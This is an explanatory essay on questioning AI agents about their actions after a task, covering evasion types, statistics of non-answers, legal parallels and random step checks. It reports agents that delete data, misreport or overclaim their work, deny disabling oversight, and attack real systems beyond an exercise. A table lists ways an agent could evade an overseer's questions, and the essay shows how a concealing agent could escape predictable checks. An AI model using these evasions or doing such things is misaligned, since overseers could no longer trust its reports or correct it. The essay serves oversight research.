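# Who chooses the questions when humans interrogate AI agents about their actions

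## Questioning an AI agent about what it did

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task in many steps, using tools to run commands, edit files or send messages. It chooses each step based on the result of the last. Once the agent has finished, an overseer has to decide whether it acted properly. The overseer may be a person or a weaker model standing in for one. Overseers have rarely watched the work and often cannot review all of it, but they can question the agent. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, call this interrogation and define it as systematically questioning a model after a task to draw out information about the model. The questions may concern the agent's actions, reasons or aims.

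Whoever chooses the questions has a good deal of influence over what the questioning reveals. An agent that is hiding a deletion can answer many questions truthfully without revealing it. Other questions leave the agent able only to admit the deletion, refuse to answer, or give an answer that the records contradict.

### The log and the report

An agent leaves two accounts of its work. The log, also called a transcript or trajectory, records each step's command and result, and often the model's chain of thought, which is the text it produced while working out what to do. The final report is the agent's summary for whoever assigned the job. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that developers seldom follow each action, so the report tends to become the main account of what changed, both for them and for any agent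 that picks up the work later.

Suppose a company has an agent move its customer database to a new server. The agent takes 1,000 logged steps, and at step 612 it deletes a backup. Its final report covers the move and the tests that passed but omits the deletion. The overseer can open any step and check it against records the agent cannot alter, such as the storage provider's list of deleted files, but doesn't have time to check all 1,000. The customers' data arrived intact, so nothing looks wrong until somebody needs the backup. Li and colleagues cite a more serious case from the press, in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live company database and then lied about it when the user asked.

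Agents' reports on their own work are often unreliable. Yang and colleagues checked 435 work reports by coding agents against the logs and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. Agents' false accounts of their own actions make up 10.3% of the user-reported failures studied in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026). In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models sets of files to review. In 67.9% of runs the agent left at least one file unopened, and in 80.4% of those runs it either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unopened files.

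Models differed greatly in how often they made false claims and how often they stayed silent. Claude Opus 5 was never silent about a gap, but it falsely claimed a full review in 59% of its incomplete runs. Grok 4.6 made that false claim in about 10% of its incomplete runs and was silent about the gap in 66%. Silence is worse for an overseer, who can check a false claim but finds no trace of an unmentioned gap in the report.

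None of these figures shows that an agent intended to deceive. *MCAIR* (2026) defines a completion report as unfaithful if the agent claims or strongly implies that it finished the task as required and the log does not support this, whatever the reason. The database report might well count as faithful under this definition, because the agent did move the database and reported that it had.

An agent's log can be too long for a person to read instead of questioning the agent. *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, examined four incidents in which the company's models had broken into outside systems during security exercises. The runs lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours, and one transcript held about 1,880 actions. Anthropic's first search, through some 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents. The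 company then scanned about 481 million transcripts by machine and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, which were too many for people to read.

A visible step can also mislead. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that tried to fix missing-table errors in a database. It added calls that should have created the tables and reported that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined its routine only after the user objected, and found that the routine had been discarding every instruction because each chunk of code began with a comment. The agent had made real edits, and someone skimming the log would have seen a sensible repair.

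The log may not contain an agent's reasons, because models do not always write out what drives a step. What they do write can also mislead readers. Monitors that Anthropic tested, which read the chain of thought, would have missed the most serious of its four incidents because the model's written reasoning led them to treat the attack as simulated.

Asking the agent a question takes little effort by comparison, and the answer can be useful even if the overseer doesn't believe it. If the agent replies that it removed one old file at step 612, the overseer can open step 612 to check.

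### What choosing a question involves

Choosing questions involves several decisions that are usually made together: the topic, the wording, the order, whether and how to follow up, and when to stop. Experiments suggest that each decision can change the answer.

The topic of a question affects how well it works. Li and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 to admit factual mistakes, gave it secret objectives, and questioned it afterwards. Asking whether it had a hidden objective worked very well, but asking whether its responses had been harmful worked less well, partly because some of the objectives, such as booking needlessly expensive flights, were undesirable without being plainly harmful. Wording matters too. Anthropic found that a model often responded differently to "What's going on?" than to a pointed question about whether it was connected to the real internet.

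Li and colleagues got the most detail from the model by starting with a multiple-choice question and then asking more open-ended ones. When they skipped that first question and asked more openly what the secret objective was, the model gave more denials and refusals. Their explanation is that an early honest answer commits the model to further ones.

The effects of choosing follow-up questions and deciding when to stop are harder to isolate, but the database case shows why these choices matter. If asked about backups, the agent might truthfully reply that it made and verified a fresh backup of the new server. An overseer who stopped there would not learn about step 612, but might if they went on to ask about the old backups.

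Different parties can control different parts of the questioning. An overseer could set the topic ("anything that cannot be undone"), leave the wording and follow-up to another model, and keep the power to stop. Li and colleagues fixed their four-question template in advance, so nobody could follow up on an odd answer. The agent can also partly set the topic of the next question, without anyone giving it that power, by answering a broad question at length on a narrow subject.

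### Three arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, the overseer chooses the questions. If the agent worked on a database, the overseer might ask, "Did you delete or overwrite anything that existed before you started?" Researchers study a similar arrangement called consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and a judge questions it.

An opposing model can also choose the questions. This second AI system is rewarded for exposing faults in the agent's account, and it can read a log that no person has time to read. One question might be, "Step 612 removed a file from the backup store. Why is that missing from your report?" The best-studied form is debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers before a judge.

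The agent can also decide what to report. The overseer makes the same request for every job, such as "List everything you did that the company might object to." This specifies very little, so the agent chooses the topics, how much detail to give and when to stop. In one version, developers train the agent to write a confession, a separate report that they reward only for honesty.

Each sample question would reveal the deletion if the agent answered honestly, but each has a different precondition. The overseer must have thought of deletions, the opposing model must have found step 612 and stand to gain from raising it, and the agent must be willing to volunteer the deletion.

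Who chooses the questions may not matter much when the agent is just careless. Yang and colleagues collected cases in which a user challenged an agent's claim and the agent conceded that the claim was wrong. They selected the cases for that concession, so they don't report how often agents concede. The hard case is strategic non-answering, where an agent hides something by declining to reply, or by seeming to cooperate while withholding what the question asked for. Two sets of experiments show how little an overseer can rely on an agent's answers, though neither settles how much of the problem is deliberate.

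### The replayed attack

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. Internet access was on by design, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. The first sign of a problem was unusual data transfers leaving UK AISI's research systems, according to its *Incident Report*. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had gone outside the exercise. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it, though no real-world harm followed, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions that affected real people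 or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the full technical account, describes a replay built to compare what the model does with what it says when asked. On long tasks, the software periodically condenses the log into a summary, from which the model continues. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 clarifications, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model resume the task from the edited summary, with another model inventing the tool results so that nothing reached the real internet. Separately, from the same summary, they asked the model directly whether attacking would harm a real person and whether it was in scope.

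After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but even with all 16, it still went on with the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 runs. Adding a section headed DO NOT ATTACK stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in the comparison frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack, perhaps partly because it more often suspected that it was in an alignment test.

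The questions here drew correct answers. An overseer who asked Mythos 5 whether the attack was harmful would have received a correct answer, but would have been badly wrong to infer from it that the model was about to stop.

The result also depends on which question is asked. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether a real person would be harmed, the gap between answers and conduct remained clear in only three models. They also questioned Mythos 5 after every turn of its continued attack, and it answered more often that the maintainer was simulated as the attack went on. A model that reviewed the tool results judged that they pointed towards the maintainer being real in 18 of 25 runs, so new evidence does not explain the change.

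Anthropic saw something similar in another incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The share of answers acknowledging a possible real-world effect peaked at about 88% soon after the model committed to the plan, fell to about 15% by action 250, and was near zero when the model published the package. It rose to around 30% after a late condensation of the log. Interrogation normally comes at the end, so it could miss an acknowledgement the model would have given earlier.

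All this evidence comes from security exercises, and the replay was a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues think the most likely explanation is motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. Its answers would then be unreliable but not strategic.

### From denial to retreat

Models in earlier experiments came closer to plain concealment. In 2024 Meinke and colleagues placed models in situations where they had a goal to protect, and some took covert actions such as disabling an oversight mechanism. When the researchers then questioned them, OpenAI's o1 mostly kept up the deception and denied what it had done, according to Li and colleagues' summary. In 2025 Li and colleagues got a similar result from GPT-4.1 before they trained it. When told to keep a secret objective confidential, it never admitted to having one.

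Results for newer models are more mixed. In the package incident, Mythos 5 sometimes admitted a small chance of real-world harm, and Anthropic's researchers then asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. In 7%, it stopped or scaled back. In one exchange, it first estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When challenged, it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 to 2% or less. Anthropic notes that when two answers contradict each other, at least one is not an honest report of what the model believes.

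An unreleased Anthropic research model of about the same ability behaved differently. Researchers told it that it had treated evidence for a simulation as decisive and explained away evidence against it, then asked whether that was biased. The model conceded at least part of the criticism in every response and all of it in 60% of them. In 28%, it went on to conclude that the environment was real. This is encouraging, but the question stated the criticism explicitly, and a model inclined to agree with its questioner would have conceded too.

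The results for o1 and these models are weak evidence of a trend, since Meinke and colleagues gave o1 something to protect and nobody gave Mythos 5 a reason to hide anything. Anthropic found no attempt by its models to conceal evidence of their actions, but one result hints at withholding. When the researchers described a follow-up question to Mythos 5 as a private note that its operators would not read, the share of answers acknowledging possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. Only the supposed audience had changed, though Anthropic does not consider the effect large.

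## Ways of not answering, and what a non-answer proves

Suppose the overseer asks the database agent, "Did you delete or overwrite anything that existed before you started?" An honest reply would mention the backup the agent deleted at step 612. An agent that wanted to hide the deletion could say no, but the overseer could disprove that with the storage provider's list of deleted files. Evasion is safer for the agent because the overseer may not notice it and will find it harder to prove than a lie. The table lists eight ways to evade this question.

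| Evasion | Sample reply |
|---|---|
| Refusal | "I'm not able to discuss individual storage operations." |
| Claimed ignorance | "I no longer have a record of which files I removed." |
| Feigned misunderstanding | "No. The new server was empty when I started, so there was nothing on it to delete." |
| Answering a different question | "Every customer record arrived intact, and all the tests passed." |
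| True but misleading statement | "I overwrote two configuration files, and I kept copies of both." |
| Vagueness, reinterpreted later | "I did some routine storage clean-up along the way." |
| Flooding with detail | A list of 640 file operations, with the deletion on line 391 under an internal file name |
| Counter-question | "Do you mean customer data, or temporary files as well?" |

After a refusal, a claim of ignorance or a counter-question, the overseer knows that the question is still unanswered. The other five replies can be mistaken for answers. The agent that talks about the new server substitutes a narrower question for the one the overseer meant, and truthfully answers "no" to it. The reply about configuration files also contains nothing false, but most people would take it for a complete list.

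A vague answer can help the agent later. "Clean-up" sounds like harmless housekeeping if nobody misses the backup, and if somebody does, the agent can say it meant the deletion. *Evasion In Question-Answer Argumentation* (1998) describes a similar advantage in hints and insinuations, where the speaker can deny any commitment to what the listener understood. Human debaters in early trials of AI debate also exploited vague wording. When an agent instead floods the overseer with detail, its reply does include the deletion, but the overseer has to find it in a list that is hardly easier to read than the log.

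### When the agent cannot answer

An honest agent could give many of the same replies. The counter-question in the table is fair, since the overseer did not say whether temporary files counted. If the software dropped step 612 when it condensed the log, "I no longer have a record" is true. The agent might also have run a script that deleted the backup without reporting the deletion. If the overseer asks why the agent did something, the model may have no reliable way of finding out.

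Models also describe their own habits poorly. In *AGENTHABIT*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had models carry out 86 everyday tasks three times each. Another model then labelled every run on 23 features of behaviour, such as when the agent asked the user questions and what it did if the user's requirements conflicted. Separately, 14 of the models answered a multiple-choice question about their typical behaviour on each feature, ten times with the options shuffled. On average, a model's most frequent answer matched its most common behaviour on 50.9% of the features, compared with 33.3% for random choice. GPT-5.6 Terra did best, at 69.6%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 was barely above chance, at 34.8%.

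Nobody had given these models anything to hide, so the mismatches look like honest mistakes. The result applies to questions about habits, such as "Do you normally tell users when you drop a requirement?" It applies much less to questions like "What did you do at step 612?", which an agent can answer by checking its log. An overseer who asks about habits should expect wrong answers even from agents that haven't misbehaved.

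A non-answer is strategic if the agent had the information, or could have got it, and replied as it did to hide it. An overseer can investigate what the agent knew by reading the text it was working from when it answered, or by giving it the full log and asking again. A claim of ignorance is much less believable if step 612 was in that text, although models sometimes overlook things in long inputs. Intent is harder to establish, and the wording of the reply rarely settles it.

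### Why people equivocate

Psychologists have studied evasion in people for decades, and much of their work suggests that the question is partly responsible. Janet Bavelas and her colleagues at the University of Victoria argued that people equivocate when every direct answer would have bad consequences but they still have to reply, a situation they called an avoidance-avoidance conflict. In *Slippery politicians?* (The Psychologist, 2003), Peter Bull gives the example of a friend who asks whether you liked an awful present. You can lie, tell the truth and hurt your friend, or equivocate by saying, "I appreciate your thoughtfulness."

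Bavelas, Black and colleagues, in *A Situational Explanation of Discourse*, tested the idea on real politicians at the Canadian Liberal Party's leadership convention in 1984. An interviewer asked 38 delegates, "Do you think the Liberals can win the next election under John Turner?" Turner's supporters could easily say yes. Supporters of his rival, Jean Chrétien, would slight their candidate by saying yes and their party by saying no. The researchers discarded interviews with procedural faults and matched the remaining delegates on sex and first language, which left six on each side. Lay judges rated the Chrétien supporters' replies as less direct and less expressive of their own opinions. Chrétien's supporters also took 1.80 seconds to start speaking, compared with 0.75 seconds for Turner's.

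The sample was very small, with six delegates in each group. The delegates had sorted themselves into groups by choosing a candidate, so other differences between the groups could have affected the results. Some of the ratings also look odd. The judges scored one reply as the most evasive of the twelve, even though it began with a direct answer, "Ah no. I really don't," before it turned to regional politics.

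The team's 19 earlier experiments are better evidence because the researchers randomly assigned people to conflict or no-conflict situations. In one, students played a Member of Parliament whom a reporter had asked to choose between two highway routes. The students wrote vague telegrams that named neither route when voters were evenly split, but they named the route that voters favoured when there was a clear preference. They had plenty of time to write, so time pressure cannot explain the vagueness.

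Bull measured the same thing in 33 British television interviews with party leaders, who gave the requested information in reply to only 46% of questions. Three well-known interviewees who were not politicians (Diana, Princess of Wales, Louise Woodward and Monica Lewinsky) answered 79% on average. Bull and his colleague Kate Mayer published a classification of politicians' non-replies in 1993, and by 2003 it had grown to at least 35 forms. The table above omits some of them, such as attacking the questioner, which Waddle and Bull later studied in 26 interviews with UK party leaders.

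During the 2001 general election, members of the public and professional interviewers questioned the same party leaders in the same six broadcasts. The leaders answered 73% of the public's questions and 47% of the interviewers'. Bull judged that 58% of the interviewers' questions put the politician in a conflict, against 19% of the public's. When an audience member asked why the railways had got worse, Tony Blair gave a reason. When the interviewer David Dimbleby asked whether he was ashamed of British railways, Blair said he was "not proud" of them. This was not a controlled experiment, and interviewers may save their hardest questions for subjects on which a politician has something to hide. But together with the randomised experiments, the comparison is reasonable evidence that some questions make almost anyone evasive.

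If models respond to conflicts in a similar way, which these studies cannot show, an overseer should look for questions that create a conflict only for a guilty agent. "Were you careless with the backups?" is awkward for any agent that handled backups. "Which files did you delete?" is easy for an innocent agent and hard only for one that must choose between an admission and a lie that the records contradict. The question about Turner worked the same way on the delegates. His supporters had no reason to evade it, so the researchers could learn something from evasive answers.

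### When listeners notice

An overseer learns nothing from an evasion they don't notice. In *The Artful Dodger*, Rogers and Norton ran four experiments on how often evasions go unnoticed. In the first, 333 people watched a four-minute mock debate in which the second speaker always gave the same answer, about universal health care. The question before it was about health care in half the clips and illegal drug use in the other half. Viewers then picked the question they thought the speaker had been asked from four options, so guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

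Among viewers given no special instructions, 88% recalled the question correctly when the speaker answered it, but only 39% did when he dodged it. The pattern was similar among viewers told to consider whether they liked the speakers, 25% of whom recalled the dodged question. Telling viewers to watch for whether the speakers answered raised recall of the dodged question to 69%.

Listeners were also more likely to remember the question when the answer strayed further from it. In the second experiment, 54% recalled the question when the speaker gave his health care answer to a question about drugs, and 70% did when he gave it to a question about the War on Terror. On a six-point scale covering trust, liking, honesty and competence, listeners gave him 2.75 for the War on Terror dodge, 3.28 for the drugs dodge and 3.46 for a proper answer. In the third experiment, viewers rated the speaker lower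 when he answered the right question while stumbling and saying "um" (2.78) than when he fluently answered the wrong one (3.24). Language models are nearly always fluent, so an overseer who judges an answer by how it sounds has little to help them spot a dodge.

Keeping the text of the question on screen during the answer raised recall of the dodged question from 39% to 88%. Rogers and Norton suspect that the summaries broadcasters often use, such as "the economy", could have the opposite effect, because a dodge may fit a vague summary.

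These viewers had not thought of the question themselves, and the experiments measured whether they remembered it, which is only a stand-in for noticing the evasion. An overseer who has just typed a question will probably remember it. The viewers were more like an overseer reading forty answers to questions somebody else wrote. Keeping each question, in full, next to its answer would be a sensible precaution.

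### Detecting evasion by machine

An overseer could also use another model to flag evasive replies. The best test of this so far comes from politics. Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2024), in *I Never Said That*, built a dataset called QEvasion from 287 interviews with US presidents between 2006 and 2023. They split questions that had several parts, which gave 3,445 pairs of questions and answers, and had people label each answer in two ways. The broad label says whether the answer is a clear reply, a clear non-reply or ambivalent, meaning that it looks like an answer but allows several interpretations. The narrow label picks one of nine types:

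- A clear reply has a single type, explicit.
- Ambivalent answers are implicit, general, partial, dodging or deflecting.
- In a clear non-reply, the speaker declines to answer, claims ignorance or asks for clarification.

People find it hard to judge whether a reply answers the question. On Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when annotators always agree, the annotators scored 0.64 on the broad labels and 0.48 on the nine types. They almost never confused a clear reply with a clear non-reply (0.97). Nearly all the disagreement involved ambivalent answers, which make up 59% of the training data according to *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026).

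In 2026 the same group ran CLARITY, a competition on the task, and 124 teams registered. *SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) reports the results on 237 new question-and-answer pairs. Systems were scored by macro-F1, which combines the share of a system's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and counts rare categories as heavily as common ones. The best system reached 0.89 on the three broad labels, well above the baseline of 0.68. On the nine types it only matched the baseline of 0.68, and the runner-up scored 0.61. Those scores are slightly inflated because the organisers accepted any annotator's label as correct.

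The winning team had its model identify the type of evasion and derived the broad clarity label from that, instead of asking the model directly whether an answer was clear. Several other high-ranking teams did the same. An overseer's monitor might therefore do better if it has to classify how a reply evades the question before judging whether it does. *PolERo* (2026) has since adapted the labels for Romanian, so others can test whether the approach works outside American presidential interviews.

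Errors remained common even among the top systems. *CSE-UOI at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) reports that nearly a quarter of the answers the third-placed system called clear in its first stage were not clear, though a second stage improved its scores. The leading entries used models such as GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1. Newer models may well do better, but scores are a limited measure when people disagree about the right label.

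A larger problem for interrogation is that these labels describe how clear a reply is, not whether it is true. "No, I deleted nothing" is an explicit reply, so a perfect classifier would pass it even if it were false. It could also pass the reply about two configuration files, because only the log shows what that reply omits. Thomas and colleagues warn against treating such systems' output as stand-alone evidence about a speaker.

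### Why silence can give a speaker away

An overseer who recognises a non-answer then has to decide what it proves. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, and Sanford Grossman, in a separate paper the same year, showed that under certain conditions a speaker cannot gain by withholding bad news. Economists usually call this result unraveling. The examples in both papers involved sellers who know how good their products are, but the argument also applies to agents.

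Suppose an agent has deleted between zero and four backups, with each number equally likely. The agent knows the number and wants the overseer's estimate to be as low as possible. It can report the true number or stay silent, but it cannot lie, because the overseer will check any number it gives against the provider's records. The overseer knows all this except the number itself. If the agent stays silent, the overseer estimates the average number of backups deleted by agents that would stay silent.

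If every agent stayed silent, the overseer's estimate would be two. An agent that deleted nothing, or only one backup, would do better by saying so. Once those agents speak up, silence comes only from agents that deleted two, three or four, and the overseer's estimate rises to three. The argument then repeats:

| Backups deleted by agents still silent | Overseer's estimate on hearing nothing | Agents that would now do better by speaking |
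|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 | 2 | Those that deleted 0 or 1 |
| 2, 3 or 4 | 3 | Those that deleted 2 |
| 3 or 4 | 3.5 | Those that deleted 3 |
| 4 | 4 | None |

In any group of silent agents, however widely their guilt varies, the least guilty is better than the group's average, so it gains by speaking. The same reasoning then applies to those still silent, until only the worst agents have no reason to speak and their silence reveals exactly what they did. The overseer doesn't have to force anyone to talk, as long as the overseer assumes the worst about silence and the agents expect this.

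The argument needs each of these conditions. If the overseer cannot check the answers, the agent can lie. If they do not notice a non-answer, as most of Rogers and Norton's viewers did not, they cannot be sceptical about it. The agent must also care about the overseer's estimate and anticipate how they will react. This fairly describes a scheming agent, but perhaps not a careless one. Finally, speaking must have no downside for the agent. If it has a legitimate reason to refuse, such as an instruction to keep passwords confidential, its silence no longer points to guilt.

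### When the speaker may not know

Unraveling depends on the speaker having the information and the listener knowing this, which is the condition most likely to fail with AI agents. The economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unraveling stops partway if some speakers lack the information, because speakers with bad news can then stay silent and be mistaken for them.

In the backup example, suppose half of all agents have lost the relevant part of their logs, regardless of how many backups they deleted, and so can't report the number. On average, those agents deleted two backups. Agents that know they deleted three or four stay silent too. The silent agents as a group deleted about 2.4 backups on average, so an agent that deleted three or four looks better by saying nothing than by telling the truth. Agents that know they deleted two or fewer still report it. If only 10% of agents had lost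 their logs, the overseer would estimate about 3.3 deletions from a silent agent, so agents that know they deleted three would report it too, and only those that know they deleted four would choose to stay silent.

A guilty agent therefore benefits from every innocent agent that cannot answer. For the same reason, if an overseer keeps full logs and lets agents search them before they reply, honest ignorance becomes rarer and silence becomes stronger evidence of guilt, even if no human reads them.

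### How much guilt a non-answer implies

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, lets us calculate how much a non-answer proves. Suppose 10% of agents are hiding something, and that these guilty agents fail to answer a particular question 60% of the time, while innocent agents fail 5% of the time. Nobody has measured these rates for real agents, so they only illustrate the calculation.

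Out of 1,000 agents, 100 are guilty and 60 of them fail to answer. The other 900 are innocent and 45 of them fail. That makes 105 non-answers, 60 of them from guilty agents, so the probability that an agent is guilty, given that it failed to answer, is

0.10 × 0.60 / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.06 / 0.105 ≈ 57%.

Suppose the overseer asks a harder question, which innocent agents fail to answer 20% of the time. The guilty agents still produce 60 non-answers, but the innocent ones produce 180, so the probability of guilt given a non-answer falls to 60 / 240, or 25%. The overseer has lost more than half of the evidence by choosing a question that innocent agents struggle with. If innocent agents failed 60% of the time, a non-answer would leave the probability at 10%, where it started.

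Even with the better question, a non-answer is far from proof of guilt. For one non-answer to imply a 95% probability of guilt, innocent agents would have to fail only about 0.35% of the time. Asking a second question helps if agents fail the two questions for unrelated reasons. If guilty agents fail each question 60% of the time and innocent agents 5%, two non-answers would then imply a 94% probability of guilt. But an innocent agent that has lost its log will fail both questions for the same reason, so the second non-answer adds almost no evidence.

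The rates will also differ between models. Song and colleagues found that when a user's requirements conflicted, most GPT and Claude models explained the conflict, whereas Qwen's and especially Google's models more often broke or changed a requirement without making this clear. An omission from a model that often leaves things out is weaker evidence of concealment than the same omission from a model that rarely does. To interpret a non-answer, an overseer needs to know how often that model fails to answer that question when it has nothing to hide. They could estimate this by asking the model the same question after test tasks in which they know nothing went wrong.

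### Legal penalties for evasion

In American civil cases, the parties must answer each other's questions before trial. Rule 37(a)(4) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure treats an evasive or incomplete answer as a failure to answer, so evasion has no advantage over silence. The other side can ask the judge to order a proper answer, and the loser of that dispute usually pays its costs. The rule creates no presumption that the evasive party is in the wrong, but if that party disobeys the order, the judge can impose much heavier penalties, such as treating the disputed facts as established or deciding the whole case against it.

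Before those penalties apply, a judge has considered the question and ordered an answer, which gives the party a chance to explain why it cannot comply. This procedure filters out many questions that an honest party could not answer, and the calculation above shows why that is worth the delay.

Rule 36 is stricter about silence. If one party asks another to admit a fact and gets no reply within 30 days, the law normally treats the fact as admitted. The other party can plead ignorance only if it states that it has made a reasonable inquiry and that the information it has or can readily obtain is not enough to admit or deny the fact. An overseer could apply the same requirement to agents by accepting "I no longer have a record" only when the agent lists the logs it searched. The overseer could then check the search, which is much easier than checking the agent's memory.

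An adverse inference is a conclusion that evidence somebody withheld would have counted against them. American law limits its use. The Supreme Court ruled in *Griffin v. California* (1965) that prosecutors may not invite the jury to treat a defendant's decision not to testify as evidence of guilt. Civil courts have more freedom. In *Baxter v. Palmigiano* (1976), the Court let a prison disciplinary board draw an inference from an inmate's silence, but noted that silence alone would not have been enough to find against him. When a party loses electronic records it should have kept, Rule 37(e) allows a judge to tell the jury to presume the records were unfavorable to that party only if the party meant to deprive the other side of them. English criminal courts may draw inferences from silence in some circumstances, but cannot convict on that basis alone.

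Some of these limits protect people's rights against the state, so an overseer questioning a company's software doesn't need to follow them. Others exist because silence is weak evidence, and those apply equally to agents. A 57% chance of guilt justifies opening the log but not concluding that the agent hid something.

Misleading answers have proved harder to punish. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked a witness whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He truthfully replied that his company had once had one, but did not mention that he had too. The Supreme Court threw out his perjury conviction, reasoning that the answer was literally true and the lawyer should have pressed him.

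Prosecutors used a different charge, obstruction of justice, against the baseball player Barry Bonds. When he was asked before a grand jury whether his trainer had ever given him anything to inject, he rambled about growing up as a celebrity's child. Rogers and Norton suggest that he was answering a different question, about how having a famous father had affected his life. A jury convicted him in 2011, but an appeals court overturned the verdict four years later. He had also answered the original question directly elsewhere in his testimony.

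Developers can penalise evasive answers more freely than courts can, because they can build the penalty into a model's training. They would still need a way to excuse honest ignorance. If they always penalise "I don't know" as heavily as a refusal, an agent that has lost its log does better by making something up, and the overseer gets a false answer instead of an admission of ignorance.

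## How the choice of questioner changes the odds of finding a hidden action

A non-answer is often weak evidence, so it helps to arrange the questioning so that little depends on interpreting one. One way is to treat every question as a request to check a single step. Someone names a step in the database job, the agent says what it did there and points to the record, and the overseer compares this with records the agent cannot alter. The step passes if the answer matches the records and the action was allowed. Otherwise it fails, including when the agent refuses, dodges or claims ignorance.

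Under this rule, the agent gains nothing by evading a question about step 612, where it deleted the backup. The deletion stays hidden only if nobody asks about that step, so the odds of finding it depend on who picks the steps.

### One bad step among a thousand

If the overseer picks steps at random, with repeats allowed, and one of J steps is bad, each pick misses it with probability 1 − 1/J, and all n picks miss it with probability (1 − 1/J)^n. The database job has 1,000 steps, so 20 picks would find the deletion only about 2% of the time. Reducing the chance of a miss to 5% takes 2,995 picks, nearly three times the number of steps, because many picks are repeats. If the overseer never repeats a step, the chance of a miss falls to 1 − n/J, and 950 checks are enough, which would still take about 79 hours at five minutes each.

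If an agent hides an action at step 612 of 1,000 and then chooses which steps the overseer checks, it can offer the 999 clean ones first. The overseer will never catch a deliberate concealer this way without checking every step. But if an agent is merely careless and picks steps without regard to what it did wrong, its choices are as useful as random ones.

An opposing model that has found the deletion needs only one check to expose it. If the model finds the deletion 30% of the time, that one check is as likely to expose it as 300 random checks, without repeats, among 1,000 actions.

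| Who picks the steps | Chance that one check finds the deletion | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer, at random without repeats | 0.1% | 950 |
| Agent hiding the deletion | 0% | 1,000 |
| Opposing model that knows of the deletion | 100% | 1 |
| Opposing model that finds it 30% of the time | 30% | 929 |

The last figure combines one check on the step the opposing model names with 928 random checks afterwards. A mediocre opponent is therefore very useful to an overseer who has time for only a few checks, but it hardly helps one who wants to be nearly certain. It also helps more when the log is longer. If it still found the bad step 30% of the time among 10,000 steps, checking the one step it names would be as likely to find the bad step as 3,000 random checks.

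That 30% is an average over jobs, though. An agent that knew what the opposing model tends to overlook could hide its actions there and push the rate towards zero. Random picking makes every step equally likely to come up, however well the agent disguises it, but the overseer still has to recognise the problem.

Random checks work much better when there is more to find. If m of the J steps are bad, the chance that n different picks all miss them is the number of ways to choose n steps from the J − m good ones, divided by the number of ways to choose n from all J. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) applies this formula to tampering with compressed language models and shows that the number of checks needed grows in proportion to J/m. With ten bad steps in the database job, 258 checks would give a 95% chance of finding at least one, and with 100 bad steps, 29 checks would be enough.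 Random questions therefore work well against an agent that skipped many of the files it was supposed to review, but are poorly suited to finding one deliberate act.

All these figures apply only if the agent cannot predict which steps the overseer will check. An agent that knew the overseer always opened every fiftieth step could delete the backup at step 612 without being caught. *NanoZK* (2026), a scheme for proving that a language model's output came from the claimed computation, has the auditor choose what to check only after the party being checked has committed to its records. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) describes how easily a designer can make checks predictable. If the designer of a hardware test publishes the random seed behind its check so that anyone can repeat it, a cheat can use the seed to prepare a wrong answer that passes.

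Small random checks can also add up over many jobs. If an agent secretly deleted one backup in every job and the overseer checked 20 different steps each time, the chance of catching it at least once would pass 95% after 149 jobs. That might deter an agent from deleting backups repeatedly, but it offers little protection if the first deletion does the serious harm.

### When enough checks have passed

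An overseer who keeps finding nothing wrong has to decide when to stop checking and accept the work. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, give a rule for this with a guaranteed error rate. In their main example, a language model draws up a conference schedule and claims that it contains no conflicts. The organiser first writes out every requirement for the schedule, then draws one at random and asks the model for the relevant records. For example, the organiser might draw the requirement that Lee's two sessions must not overlap. If the records put Lee's keynote at 10:00 to 10:30 and panel at 10:15 to 10:45, the check fails whatever the model says.

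The rule uses a false-pass bound q, the highest chance that a check passes when the claim is false, whatever the model replies. Drawing one of J requirements at random gives q = 1 − 1/J, because at least one requirement must fail if the schedule has a conflict. The organiser keeps a score that starts at 1 and divides it by q after each passed check. They reject the claim after one failed check and accept it when the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest chance of accepting a false claim that they will tolerate. For a 5% limit, the score must reach 20.

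In the database job, q is 0.999, so each passed check raises the score by only about 0.1%. The score reaches 20 after 2,995 passes, the same number as before, because the two calculations are equivalent. An overseer who never repeated a step or made a mistake could use a slightly lower q for each check as fewer steps remained, and would accept after 950 passes.

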